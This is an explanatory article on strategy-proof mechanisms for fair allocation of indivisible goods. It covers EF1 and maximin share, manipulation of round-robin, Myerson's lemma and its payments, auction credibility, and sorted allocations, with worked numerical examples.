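# Strategy-proof mechanisms for fair allocation: monotone rules, sorting by valuation, and what truthfulness costs in fairness and welfare

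## What do "fair" and "strategy-proof" mean when goods cannot be split?

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who have equal claims to them but value them differently. Heirs dividing furniture, divorcing couples and universities allocating seats in popular courses all face versions of this problem. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus described the first formal model in 1948, in which people share a cake that can be cut anywhere. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, traces the field from there to goods that cannot be split, such as cinema tickets, rooms in a shared flat or a classroom at a given hour. These goods are harder to share fairly because there may be no way to even out the shares.

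Only the people themselves know how much each good is worth to them, and they may misstate it. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information, a rule is strategy-proof, or truthful, if nobody can ever gain by misstating their values. Whether a rule can be both truthful and fair depends largely on how much the designer already knows about people's values and on whether money may change hands.

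### People, goods and reports

There are n people and m goods, and each good must be given whole to one person. Person i assigns a value v_i(g) of zero or more to each good g. Her valuation is additive, meaning that she values a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods. This excludes goods that are worth more together than separately, such as a left and a right shoe. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) defends the assumption on practical grounds, because people find it difficult to state values for combinations of goods. On Spliddit, the free fair-division website the paper describes, users divide 1,000 points among the goods.

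A mechanism takes a report from each person and returns an allocation (A_1, …, A_n), where A_i is the bundle of person i. It may also return a payment p_i for each person. Person i wants to maximize v_i(A_i), or v_i(A_i) − p_i if there are payments. Most of fair division does not use payments, partly because they would defeat the purpose when siblings divide an inheritance.

In the general setting, each person has her own private value for every good, so the designer must ask for n times m numbers. In the much narrower single-parameter setting, everyone agrees on a public weight w(g) for each good, and person i values a bundle S at v_i times w(S), where only v_i is private. Barman, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods Among Strategic Agents*, give search advertising as the standard case. The goods are advertising slots on a results page, the weight of a slot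 is the publicly known probability that a user clicks on it, and v_i is what a click is worth to advertiser i. If a click is worth $2 to her, a slot with a click rate of 0.10 is worth 20 cents each time the page appears, and one with a rate of 0.04 is worth 8 cents. Another advertiser may value both slots five times as highly, but he will rank them in the same order.

### Measuring fairness and welfare

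Two people, Ann and Ben, and four goods are enough to illustrate the main definitions.

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 24 |

An allocation is envy-free if each person values her own bundle at least as much as anyone else's, meaning v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every pair of people i and j. Suppose Ann gets a and b while Ben gets c and d. Ann values her own bundle at 19 and Ben's at 5, while Ben values his own at 13 and Ann's at 11, so neither envies the other.

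An allocation is proportional if each of n people receives at least 1/n of her value for all the goods. Here that share is 12 for both people, and they receive more, 19 and 13. With additive valuations, envy-freeness implies proportionality, because a person who values her bundle at least as much as each of the n bundles also values it at least as much as their average, which is 1/n of her value for all the goods. The converse holds for two people but fails for three, because someone can receive a third of her total value and still prefer another person's bundle.

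Neither property can always be achieved. Suppose Ann values a single good at 10 and Ben values it at 6. Whoever goes without it gets a bundle worth 0, which is less than half their value for the good, and envies the other. The only envy-free outcome is to throw the good away. A coin toss would equalise their chances beforehand, but one of them would still end up with nothing. Researchers therefore work with weaker notions of fairness.

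An allocation is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if any envy disappears once some single good is removed from the envied bundle. Formally, for every pair i and j with a non-empty A_j, there must be a good g in A_j such that v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j \ {g}). If Ann gets only a and Ben gets b, c and d, she values her bundle at 10 and his at 14, so she envies him. Without b, his bundle is worth 5 to her, so the allocation is EF1. EF1 can be lenient. In an example from Hsu, two people divide two $1 coins and a $5 note. If one gets a single coin and the other gets the rest, the allocation is still EF1, because the larger bundle is worth only $1 without the note.

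The maximin share, or MMS, is a threshold instead of a comparison. Ann imagines splitting the goods into n bundles and then receiving the one she values least. Her MMS is the most she can secure in this way:

MMS_i = max over all partitions (P_1, …, P_n) of min_j v_i(P_j)

Her best split is {a, d} against {b, c}, worth 11 and 13. No subset of her values adds up to 12, so her MMS is 11. The allocation that leaves her with a alone, worth 10, is therefore EF1 and yet below her MMS. (A related benchmark, the truncated proportional share or TPS, is never lower than the MMS and comes into its own with randomised rules.)

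An allocation can also give everyone their MMS but fail EF1, as happened to a Spliddit user in January 2016. He had entered three people who each assigned 200 points to each of five goods, and he asked why one person got three goods while the others got one each. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that any split of five equal goods into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one good, so everyone's MMS is 200, and the site's method at the time met it. But a person with one good values the three-good bundle at 600, and still at 400 after one good is removed, so the allocation is not EF1. Most people would presumably share the user's unease.

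Fairness criteria do little to ensure that goods go to the people who value them most. In the example with one good, giving it to either person satisfies both EF1 and MMS. Social welfare, the sum of everyone's values for their bundles before payments, is 10 if Ann gets the good and 6 if Ben does. With the four goods in the table, social welfare is highest when Ann gets a and Ben gets the rest, at 10 + 23 = 33.

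Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the same values. For the allocation just mentioned, it is √(10 × 23), about 15.2. If b moves to Ann, the values become 19 and 13. The sum falls to 32, but Nash welfare rises to √(19 × 13), about 15.7. Multiplication penalises a very small bundle more than addition does. If Ann doubles all her numbers, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare stays the same, whereas the one with the highest sum may change in her favour. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, for additive valuations, an allocation with the highest Nash welfare is always EF1, and Spliddit adopted this method in May 2016. In the user's example, it gives two of the people two goods each and the third person one.

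### Taking turns

The simplest way to reach an EF1 allocation is round-robin. People take turns in a fixed order, each taking her favourite remaining good, until none are left. In the version with reports, everyone submits her values once and the procedure picks for her. If Ann goes first and both are honest, Ann gets a, Ben gets b, Ann gets c and Ben gets d. Each ends up with a bundle worth 14.

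EF1 holds between any two people. In each round, the one who picks earlier chooses while the good the other will take is still available, so she values her own pick at least as much. By additivity, she also values her whole bundle at least as much as the other's, so she has no envy. For the one who picks later, set aside the first good that the earlier person took. The later person then goes first in the remaining sequence of picks, and the same comparison applies. If Ben had exactly Ann's values, for instance, he would hold b and d, worth 10 to him, while her bundle would be worth 14 to him with a and 4 without it.

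The proof requires only the person whose envy is in question to report truthfully. A lemma in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2021) states that a person who reports truthfully regards the outcome of round-robin as EF1, whatever the others report.

### A profitable lie

Truthfulness is a much stronger demand than EF1. Write b_i for the report of person i and b_−i for the reports of everybody else. A mechanism without payments is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), if for every person i, every possible report b_i and all reports b_−i,

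v_i(A_i(v_i, b_−i)) ≥ v_i(A_i(b_i, b_−i)).

With payments, each side also subtracts what she pays under that report. The condition must hold for every combination of reports by the others, even foolish ones, so an honest person doesn't need to guess what the others will report.

Round-robin fails this test. Ben hardly cares about a, so Ann can safely leave it for later. Suppose she reports 10 for b and 9 for a, and tells the truth about the rest. She now gets b first. Ben reports honestly and gets c, his favourite of the remaining goods. Ann then gets a, and Ben gets d. Her bundle {a, b} is worth 19 to her instead of 14, while Ben's falls from 14 to 13. Amanatidis and colleagues show the same manoeuvre with three goods, the smallest number for which it works.

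The gain from such lies is limited. Tao and Yang (2023), in *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond*, measure it by the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply a person's true value over all possible instances. The ratio is 1 for a truthful mechanism and 2 for round-robin with additive valuations. Ann's lie multiplies her value by about 1.36. Finding the best lie can also be hard. *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (2016) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, but *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (2019) gives a polynomial-time method for any fixed number of people. The liar must also know the others' preferences, which is perhaps the more serious obstacle among strangers but may not be one between siblings.

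### Reported fairness and true fairness

Ann's lie does not by itself make the outcome unfair. Ben still compares 13 with 11, and social welfare rises from 28 to 32. But a mechanism receives only reports. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (2023) points out that a fairness guarantee typically holds for the reported preferences, which may differ from the true ones. Whether someone finds an allocation EF1 depends only on the allocation and her own values, so only those who misreport lose their guarantee.

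Suppose that Ben also misreports, by copying Ann's true values of 10, 9, 4 and 1. If Ann were honest, this would not change his bundle, since she would take a first and he would still end up with b and d. But Ann is misreporting too, so the procedure gives her b, gives Ben a, then gives her c and leaves him d. By Ben's reported values, his bundle is worth 11 and hers is worth 13, and the envy disappears without b, so the allocation appears to be EF1 to anyone who checks the reports. By his true values, his bundle is worth 5 and hers is worth 19, or 9 without b, so the allocation is not EF1. Social welfare also drops to 18.

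EF1 can fail even when everyone plays a best reply to everyone else. *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-person example.

A truthful mechanism gives people no reason to misreport their values. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) states that, without money, deterministic truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee EF1. One way to avoid this limit is to randomise and require only truthfulness in expectation, which means that honesty maximises a person's average value over the random draw. Another is to allow payments in the single-parameter setting, where Myerson's lemma identifies exactly which allocation rules payments can make truthful.

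### Three people and six weights

In the single-parameter setting, a positive v_i cancels from both sides of the EF1 condition, which becomes w(A_i) ≥ w(A_j \ {g}). The maximin share likewise becomes v_i times a common number. Fairness therefore depends only on the public weights, and lying about v_i cannot make a fair partition unfair. Barman and colleagues add that a bidder can check whether the result is fair without knowing the others' private values or payments. Their notion of fairness compares only bundles, so a bidder who pays more for a heavier bundle is not owed compensation for the higher payment.

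In one example, six goods have public weights 9, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and three people have private values of 4, 3 and 1 per unit of weight. The good of weight 9 is therefore worth 36 to the first person, 27 to the second and 9 to the third. The weights add up to 30, so a proportional allocation would need three bundles that each weigh exactly 10. This is impossible because the bundle containing the good of weight 9 weighs either 9 or at least 12. An envy-free allocation would also need three bundles of equal weight, so it does not exist either.

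The bundles {9}, {6, 4} and {5, 3, 3} weigh 9, 10 and 11. No partition makes the lightest bundle heavier than 9, so the maximin share is 9 units of weight, worth 36, 27 and 9 to the three people. Round-robin produces {9, 4}, {6, 3} and {5, 3}, which weigh 13, 9 and 8. This partition is EF1, because removing the heaviest good from the first bundle reduces its weight from 13 to 4, but the lightest bundle weighs one unit less than the maximin share.

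Social welfare depends on the private values. Without a fairness requirement, the highest social welfare is 120, reached by giving all six goods to the first person. With the round-robin bundles, social welfare is 4 × 13 + 3 × 9 + 1 × 8 = 87 if the heaviest bundle goes to the person with value 4 and the lightest to the person with value 1. If those two people swap bundles, it falls to 72.

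## Why does a monotone rule make truth-telling the best strategy?

In the example with three people, social welfare was higher when the heaviest bundle went to the person with the highest value. To achieve this, the designer needs to know each person's value. Asking doesn't help while the bundles are free, because everybody prefers a heavier bundle and so would claim a high value. Payments can discourage people from overstating their values, but they must be set carefully, because a person who expects to pay more for a high bid may understate her value instead.

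Myerson's lemma settles when suitable payments exist. An allocation rule is monotone if, whatever the others bid, raising one's own bid never lowers the weight of the bundle one receives. Roughgarden (2013), in lecture notes from Stanford, states the lemma in three parts:

- Payments that make an allocation rule truthful exist if and only if the rule is monotone.
- For a monotone rule, only one payment rule does this, provided that a bid of zero pays zero.
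- An explicit formula gives the payments.

A designer can therefore decide who gets what, check that raising a bid never reduces what the bidder gets, and then work out the payments. Barman and colleagues build their fair auctions in this order.

The lemma goes back to Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), which considers a seller who has one object and wants as much revenue as possible. Myerson required honesty to be best only on average, for a bidder who expects the others to be honest and knows how their values are distributed. Under that weaker requirement, the bidder's average chance of winning must not fall as her bid rises. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, proved a version for dominant strategies. Their agents bear costs, like the owners of machines that process jobs, so an agent's workload must not grow as her announced cost per unit rises.

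### Why the rule has to be monotone

With everyone else's bids fixed, let w(b) be the weight a person receives when she bids b, and let p(b) be what she pays. If her true value per unit of weight is v, bidding b gives her a payoff of v·w(b) − p(b).

Now take two possible values, y and z, with y smaller than z. Her true value might be z, in which case she must not gain by bidding y:

z·w(z) − p(z) ≥ z·w(y) − p(y)

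Or it might be y, in which case she must not gain by bidding z:

y·w(y) − p(y) ≥ y·w(z) − p(z)

Both constraints must hold, because the designer doesn't know which value is the true one. Adding them cancels the payments, and what remains is

(z − y) · (w(z) − w(y)) ≥ 0.

Since z − y is positive, w(z) cannot be smaller than w(y), so the rule is monotone. This holds whatever the payments are, because they cancel.

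Suppose a rule gave a bundle of weight 5 for a bid of 2 per unit and a bundle of weight 3 for a bid of 6. Someone with a true value of 6 would pay up to 12 for the two extra units, so the heavier bundle must cost at least 12 more to keep her from underbidding. Someone with a true value of 2 would pay at most 4 for them, so the heavier bundle must cost at most 4 more to keep him from overbidding. No price difference meets both conditions, so no payments can make truth-telling the best strategy under this rule. Roughgarden's simplest example of a rule that fails in this way gives a single good to the second-highest bidder.

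### Finding the payments

The same two constraints nearly determine the payments. Rearranging them traps the difference in payment between two bounds:

y · (w(z) − w(y)) ≤ p(z) − p(y) ≤ z · (w(z) − w(y))

If the bids y and z win the same weight, both bounds are zero, so the payment is the same. If the weight jumps by h at some bid t, let y approach t from below and z approach it from above. Both bounds then approach t·h, so the payment must rise by exactly t·h at t.

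With indivisible goods there are only finitely many bundles, so under a monotone rule w(b) is a staircase with a finite number of steps. Call the bids at which it steps up the thresholds. Starting from p(0) = 0 and climbing the stairs gives the payment:

p(b) = sum, over all thresholds t up to b, of t × (growth of w at t)

The lemma often appears with an integral instead:

p(b) = b·w(b) − ∫₀ᵇ w(z) dz

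The two formulas measure the same area. When the staircase is plotted with bids on the horizontal axis and weight on the vertical axis, b·w(b) is the area of a rectangle with width b and height w(b). Subtracting the integral removes the area under the staircase and leaves the part of the rectangle above it. That part consists of horizontal slabs, one for each step. Each slab's width is the threshold and its height is the increase in weight at that step, so its area is the threshold times the increase. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* writes the payment as the integral of z with respect to the allocation, which covers both step rules and rules under which the allocation rises smoothly.

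Suppose the others' bids are fixed, and a person gets weight 2 if she bids below 1, weight 5 if she bids between 1 and 4, and weight 9 if she bids above 4. Going from weight 2 to 5 adds 3 units at a threshold of 1, which costs her 3. Going from weight 5 to 9 adds 4 units at a threshold of 4, which costs her another 16.

| Bid | Weight | Payment | Net benefit if her true value is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
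| Below 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Between 1 and 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 − 3 = 12 |
| Above 4 | 9 | 19 | 27 − 19 = 8 |

If her true value is 3, she nets 12 by bidding honestly, 8 by bidding above 4 and 6 by bidding below 1. The integral gives the same payment for the honest bid. The area under the staircase from 0 to 3 is 2 + 10 = 12, so she pays 3 × 5 − 12 = 3.

How the rule treats a bid of exactly 1 or 4 doesn't affect incentives. For example, a person whose true value is 4 nets 20 − 3 = 17 with weight 5 and 36 − 19 = 17 with weight 9, so she is indifferent between them.

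### Why no lie pays

So far the argument shows only that no other payments could make truth-telling the best strategy. The proof that these payments do so compares areas. Roughgarden presents it as a series of pictures, and Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) writes it out in algebra.

An honest person bids v and is left with v·w(v) − p(v). Substituting the payment formula cancels the first term, and her net benefit is

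∫₀ᵛ w(z) dz,

the area under the staircase from zero to her true value. This area is never negative, so an honest person never regrets taking part. Anyone else's bid may change the shape of the staircase, but for a given staircase this is the figure that a lie has to beat.

If she overbids, at some b above v, she may win a heavier bundle, but she pays for the extra weight at thresholds above her true value. Compared with honesty, she loses

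(b − v)·w(b) − ∫ᵥᵇ w(z) dz.

This is the area between the staircase and a horizontal line at height w(b), measured from v to b. A monotone staircase never rises above w(b) before it reaches b, so the loss cannot be negative. In the example, a bid of 6 puts the line at height 9. The staircase is 4 units below the line between 3 and 4, and meets it from 4 on. The area is 4, the difference between 12 and 8.

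If she underbids, at some b below v, she saves money but gives up weight that was worth more to her than it cost. Her loss is

∫ᵇᵛ w(z) dz − (v − b)·w(b),

the area between the staircase and a line at height w(b), this time with the staircase on top. Monotonicity again keeps it from being negative, because the staircase cannot dip below w(b) after b. A bid of one half puts the line at height 2. Between 1 and 3 the staircase is 3 units higher, so she loses 6, the difference between 12 and 6.

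Truthfulness requires only that lying never helps, so some lies may make no difference to the bidder. For example, a bidder whose true value is 3 would win the same bundle for the same payment by bidding 2 or 3.9.

### A price list written by the others

The payment for weight 5 is 3 wherever the bid falls between 1 and 4. Nisan, in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design*, proves that in every truthful mechanism, including those outside the single-parameter setting, a person's report can affect her payment only by changing what she gets. If two reports led to the same outcome at different payments, a person whose truthful report led to the higher payment would make the other report instead.

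The others' bids therefore fix a price list before she bids. In the example, the prices are 0 for weight 2, 3 for weight 5 and 19 for weight 9, and her bid selects one of these entries. In other words, she can buy three extra units at 1 each, then four more at 4 each. If her true value is 3 per unit, she wants the first three but not the next four, and an honest bid of 3 gets her exactly that. Monotonicity makes the unit price rise at each step, so she never has to buy expensive units to reach cheaper ones.

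An auction in which people pay their own bids lacks this separation. If she paid her bid for every unit, an honest bid of 3 would cost her 15 for a bundle worth 15, leaving her no gain. A bid just above 1 would win the same bundle for little more than 5 and leave her almost 10. How far she should lower her bid would depend on her guess about the others' bids.

When a person can only win or lose, the staircase has a single step, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Nisan calls this the critical value. If the rule gives the single good that Ann valued at 10 and Ben at 6 to the higher bidder, Ann's threshold is 6. She pays 6 and gains 4, whether she bids 7 or 700. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 6 to him. This is the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey.

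Fair division usually involves more than one step, and the first bundle is often free. In the example, someone who bids zero still receives weight 2. Anyone who receives no more than they would have by bidding zero pays nothing, so a rule can guarantee everyone a share without charging for it.

### How unique the payments are

Other payments that look reasonable can reward dishonest bids, as search advertising shows. Suppose the thresholds of 1 and 4 are the bids of two other advertisers, and higher bidders get slots with more clicks. The generalised second-price auction, which Roughgarden describes as the basis of real search advertising, charges each advertiser the next bid below hers for every click. This seems a natural extension of the Vickrey auction, but the slot with weight 9 would cost 36 instead of 19, and the slot with weight 5 would cost 5 instead of 3. An advertiser with a true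 value of 5 would net 45 − 36 = 9 by bidding honestly and 25 − 5 = 20 by bidding 2. With Myerson's payments, she nets 26 by bidding honestly and 22 by bidding 2.

Without the condition that a zero bid pays zero, the designer could also add to a person's payment, or subtract from it, any amount that depends only on the others' bids. The person cannot influence that amount, so it does not affect what she should report. Nisan proves that the designer has no other freedom in setting payments. An organiser who would rather not keep all the money could use such adjustments to refund some of it.

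Uniqueness also requires values that can vary continuously. Suppose values had to be whole numbers, and a bid of 4 won weight 5 while a bid of 5 won weight 9. The four extra units could then cost anything from 16 to 20. Someone with value 4 would not want them for more than 16, someone with value 5 would accept them for up to 20, and no one could have a value in between that would narrow the range.

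A designer who keeps the zero-bid condition can therefore raise more revenue only by changing the allocation. Myerson gives the case of a single bidder whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a seller to whom the object is worth nothing. If any positive bid wins, the threshold is zero, so the bidder pays nothing. If the seller refuses every bid below 50, the object sells half the time at a price of 50, for an average revenue of 25, but the seller sometimes keeps an object that the bidder wanted. Fair division normally hands out all the goods, so it gives up this source of revenue.

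### What the lemma assumes

The proof compares bids on a line, so each person's private information has to be one number. Ann and Ben's four goods in the earlier table do not fit, because Ann could raise her report for good a and lower it for good c, and her new bid would be neither clearly higher nor clearly lower. In such cases, a condition called weak monotonicity replaces monotonicity. The number also must not depend on what other people know. Myerson distinguishes between uncertainty about taste and uncertainty about quality: a bidder may not know how much another enjoys a painting, or whether it is an old master or a copy. In the second case, learning that an expert bid low could change what the painting is worth to her, so a fixed v no longer describes her valuation.

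The proof also assumes that people want to maximise value minus payment. Many advertisers now leave their bidding to software with a different goal. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) describes programs that buy as much value as possible while keeping the average price per unit below a target, and reports that they hold the largest market share in many regions. It limits the case for truthful bidding in each auction to bidders who maximise value minus payment without such a constraint.

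Given the price list above and a target of 3 per unit, such a program would bid above 4, because nine units for 19 cost only about 2.11 each. A person with a true value of 3 who wanted to maximize value minus payment would stop at five units. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (2026) identifies which mechanisms are truthful in a single auction when bidders also have a private minimum return on investment, so each can misreport both their value and their required return.

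Finally, the organiser has to follow the announced rule, and bidders have to believe it. In the example, the person with value 3 pays 3 for weight 5 because another bid was 1. If the bids are sealed, the organiser could claim that the other bid was 2.9 and charge her 8.70, and she would have no way to tell. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, repeat the confession of an auctioneer in Connecticut who had charged an elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was far lower. A bidder who expects this treatment should bid below her value, much as she would if the rule made her pay her own bid.

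Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, asked which auctions leave the auctioneer no profitable way to cheat without some bidder noticing. Among revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay, the ascending auction is the only one that is both credible in this sense and strategy-proof, provided bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. An auctioneer who keeps raising the price after the last rival has left risks losing the sale. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) argues that an ascending auction with suitable reserve prices also withstands secret deals between the seller and one bidder. These results are about sales, but an organiser of a fair division who keeps the payments has the same incentive to cheat.

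Dianat and Freer tested how bidding in a second-price auction changes when the seller can choose the winner and the price, using 285 participants in groups of two buyers and one seller. In one version, the rules fixed the price. In the other, the seller could pick any winner and charge any price up to the winner's bid. Theory predicts that buyers bid their full value in the first version and half of it in the second. Based on fitted lines, actual bids were about 101% and 83% of value. Sellers often overcharged but seldom took all they could, which Dianat and Freer attribute to a reluctance to break rules. Even when the rules fixed the price, only 18% of bids exactly matched the buyer's value, and 39% were above it.

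## Why does sorting people by valuation help?

Myerson's lemma gives the payments for any monotone rule, so the remaining task is to find a monotone rule whose allocations are fair and give the goods to people who value them. In the single-parameter setting, Barman and colleagues do this in two steps. The organiser first splits the goods into n bundles using only the public weights, not the bids. She then creates a sorted allocation by giving the heaviest bundle to the highest bidder, the second heaviest to the second highest, and so on, breaking ties by a rule she announced beforehand.

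### What each step contributes

Fairness comes entirely from the first step. EF1 and the maximin share depend only on the public weights here, so a fair partition stays fair no matter who gets which bundle.

Ranking people by their bids makes the rule monotone, as long as the bids don't affect what is in the bundles. A person who raises her bid may overtake others, but nobody overtakes her, so she either keeps her bundle or moves to one at least as heavy. If the organiser redrew the bundles after seeing the bids, a higher bid could improve someone's rank and still leave her with a lighter bundle.

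Rules that don't sort people by valuation can also be truthful. Suppose the organiser makes the same fair partition but hands out the bundles in alphabetical order of surname. Each person's weight is then the same whatever she bids, so the rule is trivially monotone. It is truthful and fair, and Myerson's payments are all zero.

Assigning bundles alphabetically can reduce social welfare. With the round-robin bundles of weight 13, 9 and 8 and private values of 4, 3 and 1, sorting by valuation gives a welfare of 87. Alphabetical order can give as little as 72, and a random assignment gives 80 on average, because each person has an expected weight of 10. If there is one good and only one person wants it, alphabetical order may give it to somebody else, which leaves a welfare of zero.

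For a given set of bundles, social welfare is highest when people with higher valuations get bundles with larger weights. This is the rearrangement inequality, and we can prove it by swapping bundles. If a person with value v holds weight x, and a person with a lower value u holds a larger weight y, exchanging their bundles raises social welfare by (v − u)(y − x). Repeating such swaps until none remain leads to the sorted allocation. In the example, the person with value 1 holds the bundle of 13 and the person with value 4 holds the bundle of 8, so exchanging them adds 3 × 5 = 15.

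The gain from sorting depends on how much people's private values differ. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maximizing social welfare among EF1 allocations* that round-robin already maximises social welfare when everyone has the same valuation. On a site like Spliddit, where everyone distributes the same number of points, people who also agreed on the relative weights of the goods would have the same values per unit, so sorting would change nothing.

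### Half of the best EF1 welfare

Sorting finds the best way to hand out a fixed set of bundles, but a different set might do better. In the running example, the partition {9, 6}, {5, 4}, {3, 3} has weights of 15, 9 and 6. It is EF1 because removing the good of weight 9 from the heaviest bundle leaves 6, exactly the weight of the lightest bundle. Sorting these bundles gives a total welfare of 60 + 27 + 6 = 93, and no EF1 allocation gives more.

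Finding the EF1 allocation with the highest social welfare is NP-hard even for two people. Barman and colleagues show this by a reduction from the classic puzzle of deciding whether whole numbers that add up to 2B can be split into two groups that each add up to B. Each number becomes a good of that weight, and one extra good weighs slightly more than B and more than any other good. The first person values each unit of weight slightly more than the second does, so social welfare is highest when her bundle is as heavy as possible. EF1 allows her the extra good plus at most half the weight of the rest, and she can have exactly half only if the numbers split evenly. A fast method for finding the best EF1 allocation would therefore solve the puzzle.

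A rule that always picked the best EF1 allocation would be monotone, so the only obstacle here is computation. *On the Complexity of Maximizing Social Welfare within Fair Allocations* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a fast method for two people that comes as close as one likes to the best EF1 welfare. Its method for any fixed larger number of people matches the best EF1 welfare if EF1 may fail by a small margin. But these methods use the values to choose the allocation, so a designer who wanted a truthful auction would have to prove separately that they are monotone.

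Barman and colleagues avoid the problem by showing that the choice of partition matters only up to a factor of two. Any EF1 partition, once sorted, gives at least half of the best EF1 welfare, whatever the bids. The proof compares the heaviest bundles of two partitions. List the weights in each from heaviest to lightest, as x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ. The first sequence β-majorizes the second if both have the same total and, for every k below n,

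x₁ + … + x_k ≥ β · (y₁ + … + y_k).

The key lemma is that any two EF1 partitions 1/2-majorize each other. Let P and Q be two partitions of goods with total weight W, and suppose Q is EF1.

1. The lightest bundle in Q weighs at most the average, W/n. By EF1, every other bundle in Q weighs no more than this lightest one once its own heaviest good is gone. Each bundle in Q therefore weighs at most W/n plus the weight of one of its goods.
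2. Adding this up, the k heaviest bundles in Q weigh at most k·W/n plus the weight of k different goods.
3. The k heaviest bundles in P weigh at least k·W/n, because they are at least as heavy as the average. They also weigh at least as much as any k goods, because those goods lie in at most k bundles of P.

Each part of the bound in the second step is therefore at most the weight of the k heaviest bundles in P, so the k heaviest bundles in Q weigh at most twice as much as those in P. Barman and colleagues give a slightly longer proof that treats separately the positions before and after the last one at which P has the heavier bundle. Neither proof uses the fairness of P, so the organiser can choose P by a stricter criterion, such as envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), which requires envy to vanish whichever good one removes, and still get at least half of the best EF1 welfare.

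To get from weights to welfare, rewrite the sum in terms of the k heaviest bundles. With the values 4, 3 and 1,

4x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ = 1 · x₁ + 2 · (x₁ + x₂) + 1 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

The multipliers are the gaps between neighbouring values, followed by the lowest value. They are never negative, because the values run from highest to lowest. So if each bracket for P is at least half of the same bracket for Q, the sum for P is at least half of the sum for Q. The formula gives 13 + 44 + 30 = 87 for round-robin and 15 + 48 + 30 = 93 for the best EF1 partition, so round-robin reaches about 94% of the best EF1 total.

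No better constant is possible for arbitrary EF1 partitions. Suppose there is one good of weight 1 and many tiny goods with a total weight of n − 1. One partition puts the large good in its own bundle and divides the tiny goods into n − 1 bundles, each also of weight 1. Another spreads the tiny goods evenly over all n bundles, so the bundle with the large good weighs 2 − 1/n. This partition is also EF1, because without the large good that bundle weighs the same as the others. If only one person values the goods, the first partition gives her a weight of 1 and the second gives her 2 − 1/n, and the ratio approaches one half as n grows.

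The perfectly equal partition is the worse of the two here. Round-robin would come close to the better one, because whoever picks first takes the large good and then an almost equal share of the tiny ones. The example therefore doesn't rule out a better guarantee for round-robin specifically.

The guarantee is as low as 1/2 because a single good can be heavy. If no good weighs more than a fraction ε of the average bundle, the first step of the proof bounds every bundle in Q by (1 + ε)·W/n, and the guarantee rises to 1/(1 + ε). For example, when the heaviest good weighs a tenth of the average bundle, any EF1 partition reaches at least 10/11 (about 91%) of the best EF1 welfare.

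These fractions leave out the welfare lost by requiring EF1. In the running example, giving everything to the person with value 4 yields 120, but the maximum under EF1 is 93. The loss can be far greater if there are many identical goods and only one person wants them, since EF1 leaves her with about 1/n of them. Bu and colleagues prove that a factor of n is the worst case when people's total values may differ. A sorted allocation never does worse than this, because the highest bidder always gets at least an average bundle.

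### Payments and envy in the running example

Suppose the organiser uses the round-robin bundles and all three people bid honestly. The person with value 4 would receive a bundle of weight 8 if she bid very low. The weight rises by 1 when her bid passes 1 and by another 4 when it passes 3, so she pays 1 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 13. The person with value 3 outbids only the lowest bidder and pays 1. The person with value 1 pays nothing.

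If the person with value 3 bids 5 instead, he overtakes the person with value 4 and wins the bundle of 13. He pays 1 for the first extra unit and 4 for each of the other four, or 17 in total. The bundle is worth 39 to him, so he is left with 22. If he bids his true value of 3, he is left with 27 − 1 = 26.

EF1 permits some envy of other people's bundles. Once payments count as part of what each person gets, none remains:

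| Value per unit | Weight 13 for a payment of 13 | Weight 9 for a payment of 1 | Weight 8 for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **39** | 35 | 32 |
| 3 | 26 | **26** | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | **8** |

The figures in bold are what people receive. No one would be better off with another person's bundle and payment, because the price of each step up in weight is the valuation of the person just below it. People above the step value the extra units at that price or more, and people below it value them at that price or less. Two people are indifferent between their own position and the next one up.

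*Envy Freedom and Prior-free Mechanism Design* (Devanur, Hartline and Yan, 2012) shows that sorting by valuation is necessary, as well as sufficient, for payments to remove envy. Suppose the organiser gave weight 8 to the person with value 4 and weight 13 to the person with value 1. The person with value 4 would envy the other unless the heavier bundle cost at least 20 more, and the person with value 1 would envy the other if it cost over 5 more. No payments satisfy both conditions. An alphabetical assignment can therefore be truthful and EF1 but still leave envy that payments cannot remove.

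However, a range of prices can prevent envy after payment, while truthfulness fixes the prices. Devanur and colleagues also work out the highest payments that leave no envy and no losses. These payments charge each step at the value of the person just above it. In the example they are 27, 11 and 8, for a total of 46 instead of 14. The person with value 4 could then bid 3.5, keep her bundle and pay 25 instead of 27, so the scheme rewards underbidding.

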